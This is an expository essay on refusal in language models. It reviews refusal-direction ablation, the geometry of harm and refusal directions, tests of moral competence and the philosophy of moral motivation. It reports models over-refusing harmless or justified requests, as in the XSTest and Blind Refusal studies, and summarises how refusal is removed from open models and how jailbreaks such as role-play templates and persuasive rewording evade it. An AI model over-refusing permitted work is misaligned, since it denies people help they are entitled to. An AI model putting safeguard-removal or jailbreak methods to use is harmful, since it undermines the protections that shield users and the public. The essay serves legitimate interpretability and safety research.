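# Reasoning About Harm Without Refusal in Language Models

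## How refusal is trained, located and removed

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The companies that build them train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone. Since 2024, researchers have known how to find and delete part of what produces refusal inside a model. Papers call this deletion ablation; a plainer name is refusal removal. The altered model complies with most requests it used to refuse.

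If someone asks an ordinary model why poisoning a well is harmful, it treats the question as innocent and explains that people will drink the water with no way of knowing it is poisoned, and will fall ill or die. A model whose refusal has been removed might give the same answer, give a worse one, or treat the poisoning as a neutral matter of chemistry. It might also explain the harm well and then help the next user cause it. The result would be evidence about whether safety training teaches a model anything about harm or attaches a habit of declining to knowledge the model already had.

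### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word better. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write five more questions, because both occur in the text it learned from. That text covers wells, poisons and murder trials, but developers have not yet trained the model to behave as an assistant.

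Further training turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this stage as making the model an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values. Safety training is the part of this process that aims at safe behaviour, and refusal is its most visible result. Refusal is so common that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) characterises instruct models as fulfilling harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

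*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), describes how the company traditionally trained its models to either comply or refuse, based on what the user seemed to intend. For the reasoning models o1 and o3, this training had two steps. In supervised training, the model learned from example answers, each preceded by written reasoning that referred to a safety policy, and a second model filtered out examples with unsafe answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produced its own answers and received a reward based on whether it had refused correctly.

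With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, which scores the answer instead of the request. One score between 0 and 1 measures how helpful the answer is, another between 0 and 1 measures how well it keeps to the safety policy, and the reward is their product. With invented numbers, a very helpful but unsafe answer would get 0.9 × 0 = 0. A refusal with an explanation and a lawful alternative might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a curt refusal would get less. The model can also score well by giving general information and leaving out the operational detail. Because a model trained this way can be careful without refusing, counting its refusals will miss some of its caution.

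Refusal is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has sections on safe completions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted those models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusal). But trained refusal is only one layer of protection in a commercial product. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists it alongside offline detection and separate classifiers that screen for misuse. Refusal removal acts on the model itself, so experiments with it provide little evidence about those outer layers.

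Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, which they train to be helpful but not to refuse. They use it to measure abilities that refusal would hide. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, but Anthropic could measure the helpful-only version's ability, which was well below what an autonomous operation would need.

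Helpful-only models would be an obvious place to study harm without refusal, but outsiders can rarely get access to them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) observes that companies typically keep versions without safety measures private. Independent researchers therefore tend to start from an openly released instruct model and remove its refusal. Unlike a helpful-only model, the resulting model once learned to refuse, and it may keep whatever else its safety training taught it. If it gives a good answer about the well, that training might be part of the reason.

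### Activations, directions and probes

Following a question through a model helps show what refusal removal takes out. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates it in a series of steps. Zhao and colleagues write each update as a sum. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the old list, and a small network adds a contribution computed from the token's own list. The list for the last word of the question about the well can therefore carry information about the whole question. These activations change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

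A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a map, and the same geometry applies to a list of four thousand, though nobody can picture that space. For example, a model reading film reviews might have activations of only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for enthusiastic reviews and (1, 1) for hostile ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), an arrow along the first axis that serves as a direction for enthusiasm. A new review's position along this direction gives an estimate of how enthusiastic it is. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference of means, rescaled to length one, as the standard way of finding a direction.

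The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. Research on refusal requires only the weak version, and only for the features being studied.

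Researchers use directions in two ways. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from the activations. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the total passes a threshold. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists both under linearity, together with the stronger claim that activations are sums of such directions. It also finds that the effect of steering is roughly proportional to its strength at first and then tapers off.

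Probing and steering support different conclusions. If a probe can distinguish well-poisoning from well-digging, the difference is present in the activations, but it may have no influence on the reply. Steering comes closer to showing a cause, because it changes the activations and the output changes with them.

Both depend on having found the right direction, which is difficult for refusal. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that occur together in the data. Most requests that instruct models refuse are harmful, so comparing refused with accepted requests also compares harmful with harmless ones. The resulting direction could stand for refusal, harm, or a blend of the two, and deleting a blend would damage both.

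### One direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found one direction whose deletion largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions and, by their account, had little effect on its other abilities. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions too.

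Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories and found that each had its own direction. Refusals based on safety or content policy lay closer to one another than to refusals based on a missing ability or a vague request. Yet steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The paper proposes that refusals share a common core, with category-specific parts that mostly shape the style of the reply. *Minionese* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions capable of mediating refusal.

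These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Deleting one direction can disable most refusals if it runs through a shared core, even when the full mechanism has more dimensions. "The refusal direction" is best understood as the single direction that most effectively controls the behaviour. The models of 2024 also predate safe-completions, so the 2024 result cannot establish whether one deletion would have as much effect on a model with several ways of being careful.

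### How much of one signal survives the loss of another

Suppose that a model has one direction for refusal and another for harm. What deleting refusal does to the harm signal depends first of all on the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two arrows a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

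In a two-dimensional example, refusal is the arrow (1, 0) and harm is the arrow (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. Deleting the refusal direction means setting the first number of every activation to zero. The harm arrow becomes (0, 0.8), which is 80% of its original length, even though only refusal was targeted. In general, if the cosine is c, the deletion removes a part of length c from the harm arrow, and by Pythagoras's theorem the remaining part has length √(1 − c²).

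| Cosine between harm and refusal | Angle | Share of the harm signal that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 80% |
| 0.977 | 12° | 21% |

The signal shrinks slowly at first, then quickly as the cosine nears 1. A rise from 0 to 0.6 removes only a fifth of it. Even at 0.9, 44% remains, and all of that is lost between 0.9 and 1. The same rule applies to directions for two kinds of refusal. For Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.252, or about 75 degrees, between a direction for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing requests that involve self-reference. Deleting one should leave about 97% of the other, and the paper found that each deletion selectively reduced its own kind of refusal.

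A cosine also has to be compared with what chance would give, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the chance value for unrelated directions in the open model OLMo-3 at 0.012, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but about eight times the chance value. At the last position before the reply begins, the same model's activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and the 95th percentile for chance pairs rises to 0.41, so a cosine of 0.1 there is well within the range expected by chance.

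The toy example measures the length of the remaining harm signal, which is only a rough guide to what the signal can still do. With 21% of it left, harmful and harmless requests are closer together but remain separate. A probe could still distinguish them if little else varies along the remaining part, while later steps of the model that respond only to a strong signal might stop responding. Conversely, nearly all of the harm signal may survive and the model's answer about the well may still get worse, if the model arrives at that answer partly through its tendency to refuse. Geometry alone cannot rule this out, because later computations that used the deleted part now receive different input.

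The angle between the harm and refusal directions determines how much deleting the refusal direction directly damages the model's representation of harm. Published estimates of this angle vary widely. Zhao and colleagues put the cosine at around 0.1 in Llama 2, but *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found the two directions close enough in several models to treat as approximately one. Chua and colleagues found that the cosine also rises and falls from one processing step to the next within a single model.

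## What counts as reasoning about harm

A model that has lost its refusal direction may keep its signal for harm, but a signal that separates well-poisoning from well-digging is the least that "reasoning about harm" could mean. The phrase covers at least five abilities:

- Recognition: the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless content.
- Verdict: when someone asks whether poisoning a well is harmful, the model correctly answers yes.
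- Explanation: the model can set out who would be hurt, how, and how badly.
- Transfer: the model gets unfamiliar cases right, including harmful ones that look innocent and innocent ones that look harmful.
- Use: the model's judgement affects what it does when someone wants help with the poisoning.

Verdict and explanation together make up harm judgement, the model's explicit answer to whether and why something is harmful.

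The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, draws a coarser distinction between analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person can have one without the other. They may know the right action and not feel inclined to take it, or may reason badly about ethics and still behave well by instinct. On this division, use is practical and the rest of the list is analytical.

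### The evidence each ability needs

To show that a model recognizes harm, researchers train a probe on some requests and test it on others. The test has to include requests with misleading wording, because otherwise a probe that has learned only vocabulary could pass. *XSTest* (2023) supplies 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as one asking how to kill (stop) a Python process. A probe that marks this prompt as harmful is probably detecting the word "kill" rather than harm.

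It is easy to get a model's verdict on whether a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues did so by appending a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the original request. But a model can give the right verdict for bad reasons. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, and a safety-trained model that answers "No" may be judging the request harmless or declining to deal with it. The verdict can also depend on the format of the question. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, interviewed the philosopher Joshua May about a *Nature* paper on testing models' ethics. The paper describes models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open answer. A verdict should stay the same across such changes before anyone relies on it.

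Explanations contain more to check, but models' training data includes many of them. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini (2026), with May and others, call this the facsimile problem in their *Nature* paper. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. A fair test would use cases unlikely to appear in the model's training data, and would score its answer against a list, written in advance, of who is affected and how seriously.

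Testing transfer means changing one fact at a time. May's example is lying to a spouse, which people normally condemn but accept if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the lie makes no difference. Someone testing a model on the well case could replace the poison with a measured dose of chlorine, which disinfects the water, and see whether the verdict changes. They could also change only the colour of the bucket, which should not affect the verdict.

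A correlation between judging requests harmful and refusing them does not show that a model uses the judgement when it refuses. The same alarming words might trigger both responses, with the judgement playing no part in the refusal. To test for use, researchers would have to change the judgement, hold everything else as fixed as they can, and see whether the action changes. Whether the judgement affects the action is a practical question, because some agents judge an action unsafe and still prefer it.

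A fluent lecture on the dangers of a poisoned well is therefore limited evidence of reasoning about harm. It shows that the model can give a verdict and an explanation for that case. It also implies recognition of some kind, since a model whose activations were identical for poisoning a well and digging one would have to give the same answer to both. But poisoned wells are common in the training text, so the lecture is weak evidence of transfer to unfamiliar cases, and it is no evidence of use.

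### Harm, wrongness, policy and refusal

All five abilities concern harm, which means leaving someone worse off in health, money, freedom or something else that matters to them. Harm is easy to confuse with wrongness, policy breaches and grounds for refusal. Calling an act wrong is a moral judgment. A policy breach is a conflict with a developer's written rules. A request is worth refusing if declining would turn out better than answering, given who is likely to ask and what the answer would add.

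| Case | Does it harm anyone? | Is it wrong? | Does it breach a typical policy? | Is it worth refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill the lights in my room?" | No | No | No | No |
| A surgeon opens a consenting patient's chest | It injures, for a larger benefit | No | No | No |
| Someone breaks a promise to phone a friend, whose phone was off all day anyway | No | Arguably | No | No |
| A label warns that mixing two cleaning products gives off deadly fumes | No, it prevents harm | No | No | No |
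| A courteous user wants a letter that will trick pensioners out of their savings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system that relied on alarming words would flag the lights, the surgery and the warning label but miss the fraud letter. The lights example comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also tested harmful requests reworded to persuade the model, the same technique as in the courteous fraud letter. The surgery example tests whether a system treats every injury as a harm overall. The promise example tests whether it equates wrongness with harm, though a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might say that breaking the promise was not wrong.

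In the table, policy and worth refusing agree in every row, but they can differ in other cases. Asking how to stage a massacre for a television show is harmless if the request is sincere, yet *XSTest* suggests that refusing it may be worthwhile, because it would block simple jailbreaks that rely on a fictional setting. A shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, but a thief could use the same words, so the text alone may not be enough to decide whether to answer.

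Policies also differ, but *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to different policies, expects the labels on *XSTest*'s prompts to change very little under two well-known moderation policies, with most disagreement limited to a small group of prompts that includes some privacy questions. The prompts are therefore useful for detecting whether a model relies on keywords, but poorly suited to distinguishing a sense of harm from knowledge of a rulebook.

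Confusing harm with policy matters for the experiments on directions. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections built to test safety training, and their ordinary harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. A direction that separates the two might track harm, or it might track whether developers forbid the request, which is a different property even though most forbidden requests are harmful. To tell these apart, researchers would need requests that are harmful but permitted, such as a healthy adult's question about how to take up cigars.

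A model can also refuse when it partly understands why it should help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In the first group of requests, the rule was just and properly applied. In the second, the rule was clearly unjust or absurd, came from someone without the authority to impose it, or warranted an exception for a compelling reason. Across 18 model configurations, models helped with 4.2% of requests in the first group and 24.6% in the second. They still declined 59.6% of requests that needed no independently dangerous knowledge.

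In 57.5% of the cases with a defective or outweighed rule, the models discussed whether the rule should be obeyed, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Pattison and colleagues' conclusion that something consistently overrides the models' normative competence seems a little strong. Their coding counted a discussion whether or not the model agreed that the rule was bad, and human reviewers found that the language model doing the coding reported too many discussions. But the result shows that moral discussion in an answer is a poor guide to whether the model will help.

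### Does judging an act wrong require being moved?

Suppose a model's response states that poisoning a well would kill people and be wrong, but still helps the user do it. Did the model understand that the act was wrong? Philosophers have long debated the same question about people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out the two main positions.

Motivational internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at least slightly motivated to do it. A stronger desire can outweigh this motivation, and most internalists accept that depression or weakness of will can block it altogether. Motivational externalism holds that the link between judgement and motivation is contingent. Moral judgements usually motivate people because people usually also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral.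 Someone without such a desire could make the same judgement and feel no motivation to act.

Michael Smith's argument for internalism starts from how people change their minds:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her judgement about what is right, her motivation reliably changes with it. If Jones protests outside an abortion clinic and Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible, people would expect Jones to stop protesting.
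2. If motivation belongs to the judgement itself, this needs no further explanation.
3. If it does not, Jones must have a separate desire that follows her judgement wherever it goes, and the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right.
4. But good people care directly about justice or the welfare of those they love. Caring about these only because they are right would be, in Smith's word, a fetish.
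5. So internalism gives the better explanation.

Externalists reject steps 3 and 4. David Copp suggests that a person might be disposed to want whatever she judges right, without a standing desire to do the right thing. Sigrun Svavarsdottir accepts that people have a desire to be moral but denies that it is odd. People who want to be moral can also care directly about their friends, and a wish to help that began as a wish to be moral can later motivate them on its own.

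The best-known argument for externalism relies on an imagined figure called the amoralist:

1. If internalism is true, nobody could sincerely and competently judge an act wrong while remaining completely unmoved.
2. We can conceive of exactly such a person, who is rational, uses moral words correctly and does not care.
3. If we can conceive of such a person, the amoralist is conceptually possible.
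4. So internalism is false.

Internalists usually dispute step 2. They say the supposed amoralist either has not mastered moral concepts or uses them in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong".

A harder case for them is a woman who has worked for 20 years to help the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses the motivation, but still judges that she ought to help. She isn't depressed, and nothing suggests she has forgotten what "ought" means.

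Some internalists respond with deferred internalism, which requires only that some relevantly connected moral judgement comes with motivation. That could be the woman's own earlier judgement or, on a communal version, the judgements of the people around her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enough qualifications of this sort make it unclear how much still separates internalists from externalists. Externalism at least has the simpler account of the retired aid worker.

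### The evidence from psychopathy

Both sides have looked for real amoralists. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. If psychopaths make the same moral judgments as other people but do not care, they are real examples of what step 2 of the amoralist argument describes.

Some studies suggest that psychopathy affects moral choices without affecting moral judgments. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, healthy people and offenders who were not psychopaths. All three groups judged harm through physical contact less permissible than harm at a distance. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar split in its title. The review *Rational, emotional, or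 both?* also links psychopathy to choosing to sacrifice someone for a greater benefit, but not to judging such actions acceptable.

But moral judgement in psychopathy does not seem to be entirely intact. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled data from 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. The average may hide a more specific gap. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people who scored high on psychopathy judged physical harm much as others did, but saw no moral difference between threatening someone with injury and a neutral act. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that separate several influences on answers to moral dilemmas, and describes weaker sensitivity to moral norms in people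 with high psychopathy scores as a very robust finding.

*Psychopaths and blame* discusses a study by Aharoni and colleagues in which participants sorted violations into moral and merely conventional ones, knowing that exactly half belonged in each group. Psychopathy overall did not predict worse performance, though its emotional component did, and intelligence explained 54% of the variance in answers. An intelligent person can work out how other people use the word "wrong" and copy them. A language model has far more examples to copy from, so a good score on this kind of sorting task would be even weaker evidence about a model.

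According to Adina Roskies, people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are a "walking counterexample" to internalism, because they reason morally at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and lack the usual skin response to emotional material. Critics reply that these patients have lost moral concepts, or use moral words only to report what others call right or wrong, or are motivated after all. Patients injured late in life do not become violent, but it is unclear whether moral judgement or only habit restrains them. Roskies herself calls the evidence inconclusive, since nobody has yet run the best-designed tests. Many internalists would also deny that experiments can refute a claim about concepts.

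### What the two views imply for a model that helps anyway

Both views accept that someone can understand a harm without being moved by it, because "This will kill people" is a factual belief, like the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection. So a model that correctly explains the deaths and then helps with the poisoning could have understood the harm perfectly well. The two views disagree only if its explanation also includes the claim that the poisoning would be wrong.

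Internalists could say that the model uses "wrong" in inverted commas, reporting what people call wrong without judging anything itself. They could also say that the judgement may have motivated the model slightly but was outweighed by its training to be helpful, in which case one might look for traces such as added warnings or less complete help. Deferred internalism can more easily accept that the model makes a moral judgement. If researchers have removed the model's refusal, it resembles the retired aid worker, in that it used to decline when it made the same judgement. On the communal version, the answer depends on whether a model belongs to the community of people whose moral beliefs it learned from, and it is hard to see how an experiment could settle that.

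For an externalist, the model's judgement could be genuine and complete, and removing refusal would then have cut whatever connected it to action. On this view, helping with the poisoning does not prove that the model lacks a genuine judgement, but evidence that it understands the harm would still have to come from how it explains the harm and whether it can apply that understanding to new cases.

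Both descriptions assume, perhaps wrongly, that refusal does for a model something like what motivation does for a person. A model might instead refuse from trained habit, without using its judgement, much as habit might explain the restraint of the brain-injured patients. If so, removing refusal would not show whether judgement and motivation can separate, because the two were never connected.

Jesse Prinz treats internalism as the psychological thesis that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes, and that those attitudes motivate. This kind of internalism predicts that if a model's moral judgements were built in an analogous way, removing the part that makes it refuse would also damage its judgements about wrongness. If those judgements stayed intact, that would count against the analogy, but not against Prinz's claim about people.

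### Testing competence instead of answers

Most researchers who test models ask whether correct answers come from the right considerations, and leave motivation aside. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant facts. They borrow the terms from Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from what the speaker says on a given occasion. Their proposals include using adversarial cases that no model has seen and changing both relevant and irrelevant details in each case. They also want tests suited to different cultures, since acceptable answers vary by culture.

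"Competence" can also have a stronger sense, which includes use but also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models do not have competence in this sense, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that existing tests mostly give models a scenario with the moral features already highlighted, then check the verdict. They score five things separately: finding the relevant features, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, combining these into a judgement, and noticing when information is missing. *Position* (2026) adds that tests have concentrated on whether models share people's values and neglected whether they can apply a norm correctly in a particular case. A model could agree that injury is bad, for example, but fail to see that a surgeon who cuts into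 a patient to operate has done nothing wrong.

Researchers dispute how well models do on such tests. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had philosophers write detailed scoring criteria for moral cases, and by Lazar's account the best models met roughly 60 to 70% of them. But nobody had measured how people would score on the same task. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, and the models' lists captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' lists. The low MoReBench scores may have come largely from a prompt that did not draw out everything the models could say.

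A separate test is whether models can identify what matters morally when a case includes distractions. When Kilov and colleagues added irrelevant detail to their 12 cases, models' performance tended to fall relative to people's. In later work with 1,000 cases, Lazar's group found that capable models picked out much the same morally relevant features with and without distractions. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy to tell good models apart, and that whoever writes a short case has already picked out most of what matters. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. He and Lazar are partly applying different standards, because Lazar is reporting scores on written cases and May wants evidence that models reached their answers for the right reasons.

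*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes another approach, which needs no human answer key. It would measure competence by structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. Tests of coherence, which Lazar considers the frontier for models, are similar. His group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one person to saving a thousand. The model chose repeatedly between each rung and a set of 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose higher rungs at least as often as lower ones. A base model scored 10%, and the best models scored 70 to 80%.

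These scores measure models' stated preferences. Lazar does not expect models' actual choices to match them, and he calls his lab's focus on analytical competence a bet that such competence will help with practical competence.

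## Whether refusal and harm are represented separately

Most requests that models refuse are also harmful, so researchers separate harm from refusal by studying a model's mistakes, which are the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses. Suppose a model agrees to write a letter that tricks pensioners out of their savings. If a signal in its activations tracks harm, the signal should be similar to the one for harmful requests the model refused. If it tracks refusal, it should be similar to the one for harmless requests the model answered.

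### Where the mistakes fall

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that separate the request from the model's reply. Activations at both positions can carry information about the whole request, but the markers affected how often the models refused. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests with the markers and 58.9% without them, and the other two models showed smaller drops.

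At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests it answered. A new request with activations h then gets the score

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests).

With invented cosines of 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.3, and a positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. Requests the model handled correctly can't show whether the score tracks harm or refusal. The mistakes can, and they changed sides between the two positions:

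| Type of mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Llama 3 refused some harmless requests, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy called a strangle. On average, the model's internal representations of these requests resembled those of harmless requests when it finished reading them and those of refused requests a few tokens later.

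The pattern at the first position held in every layer (step of processing) of all three models. At the second position, the refusal pattern appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of mistake were sorted by harm in all three models only at the last token of the request.

These are averages, and some individual requests fell on the wrong side. The refused harmless requests all came from *XSTest*, the collection of innocent prompts with alarming words, and the answered harmless requests included the rest of that collection. At the first position, the refused *XSTest* prompts might therefore lie near the answered ones partly because the same people wrote both in the same style, which weakens the evidence that this position tracks harm in general. The evidence that refusal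 dominates at the second position is fairly good, because style can't explain why the same prompts change sides a few tokens later.

The same scores suggest that some jailbreaks leave the model's recognition of harm intact, while others interfere with it. When a nonsense suffix or a role-playing template got a prompt past refusal, the refusal score generally fell, but the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, sometimes made the request score as harmless.

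### Reversing the meaning of yes

The harmfulness direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average activation just before the reply for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is around 0.1, which looks small compared with the values for whole requests. The activations of new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14.

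A low cosine similarity between the two directions doesn't show that they do different things. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests at the best layer, Llama 3 refused 94% of them. Adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2, but where it worked, it also produced refusals. A model might refuse because it now represents the request as harmful, or because the added direction pushed it towards refusing, and the output would look the same either way.

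The reply inversion task distinguishes between these explanations by using "yes" to mark a request as harmful. After each request, the researchers asked the model whether it could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". If a direction makes the request look harmful to the model, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly". If the direction only pushes the model towards negative, refusing words, the answer should stay "No".

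The results for Qwen2 fit this reasoning. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar with other wordings of the question and with Llama 3.

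However, subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly". If every changed answer reflected a changed judgement, the refusal direction would affect judgements of harm too. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a surface effect on the model's choice of words. That reading is reasonable, but it means that the inversion task alone cannot show whether refusal and harm are represented separately. The stronger argument combines that task with the ordinary steering test. Steering with the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request and say "Certainly" when asked about harm. A change in how harmful the request seems to the model would explain both results, whereas a mere push towards negative or agreeable words would not.

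A model that answers "No" in this task has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. Steering towards refusal mostly produced "No", so the refusal direction may have more to do with the words models use when they decline than with a decision to decline.

The two directions weren't tested in quite the same way. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the harm question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. The opposite results could therefore depend partly on where each direction was added. Still, if the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it to the request should have changed the model's answer to the harm question, and it barely did.

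A later replication by Reblitz-Richardson had mixed results. Steering along a harm direction changed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, in an initial test, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that test, steering along the harm direction changed no replies and shifted the model slightly towards answering "safe". The comparison with random directions matters because any large enough disturbance can change a one-word answer. Llama 3.1 is a newer model than the Llama 3 used in the original experiment, so this failure doesn't directly refute the earlier finding, but the causal evidence now comes mainly from Qwen models.

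### One harmfulness direction or many

To see whether models represent all harmful requests alike, Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. This is consistent with the model distinguishing several kinds of harm but refusing them all in much the same way.

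Steering gave a similar result. The researchers took requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracted a harmfulness direction, and counted how often Qwen2 then said that the request was harmless:

| Category that supplied the direction | Answers of "No" at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

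Political campaigning is an odd category to include because asking a model for campaign material might breach a company's policy without harming anyone. Its low figure could therefore partly reflect the difference between harm and policy. That difference is less able to explain the result for adult content, which matched the violent category perfectly despite having a different subject.

The harmfulness direction also works less well on unfamiliar data. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by their harm score and tested it on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The Qwen2 version detected only 20 to 51% of the unsafe examples, depending on the category. When the researchers gave it a small number of examples from the category, such as 50, it detected 83 to 95%. The activations evidently contained the information, but the original average had missed much of it. "The harmfulness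 direction" is therefore a name for an average over whichever harmful requests the researchers collected, so deleting it, or showing that it survives, would not tell us what happened to the model's representation of every kind of harm.

Other researchers have looked in finer detail than whole directions by using sparse autoencoders. These break activations into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yeo and colleagues that found some separation between harm features and refusal features, with the harm features often responding to dangerous words in the prompt. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied the features that influence refusal in two small open models. They found that some concern harm and violence, most seem to concern punctuation or computer code, and others are backups that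 become active only when the first ones stop working.

These findings complicate the idea that a distinct concept of harm triggers a separate refusal mechanism. Features that respond to dangerous words may be closer to a keyword filter than to a concept of harm. However, the label "punctuation" may be wrong. A language model wrote the feature descriptions from examples of text in which each feature was active, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that the choice of examples could have made the descriptions inaccurate.

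### What the refusal decision depends on

Even if harm and refusal have separate directions, a model could still compute one from the other, just as an alarm can depend on a separate smoke detector. In a September 2026 preprint, Reblitz-Richardson asks whether refusal in four open models (OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS) depends on everything a model represents about right and wrong or on some smaller part, such as harm.

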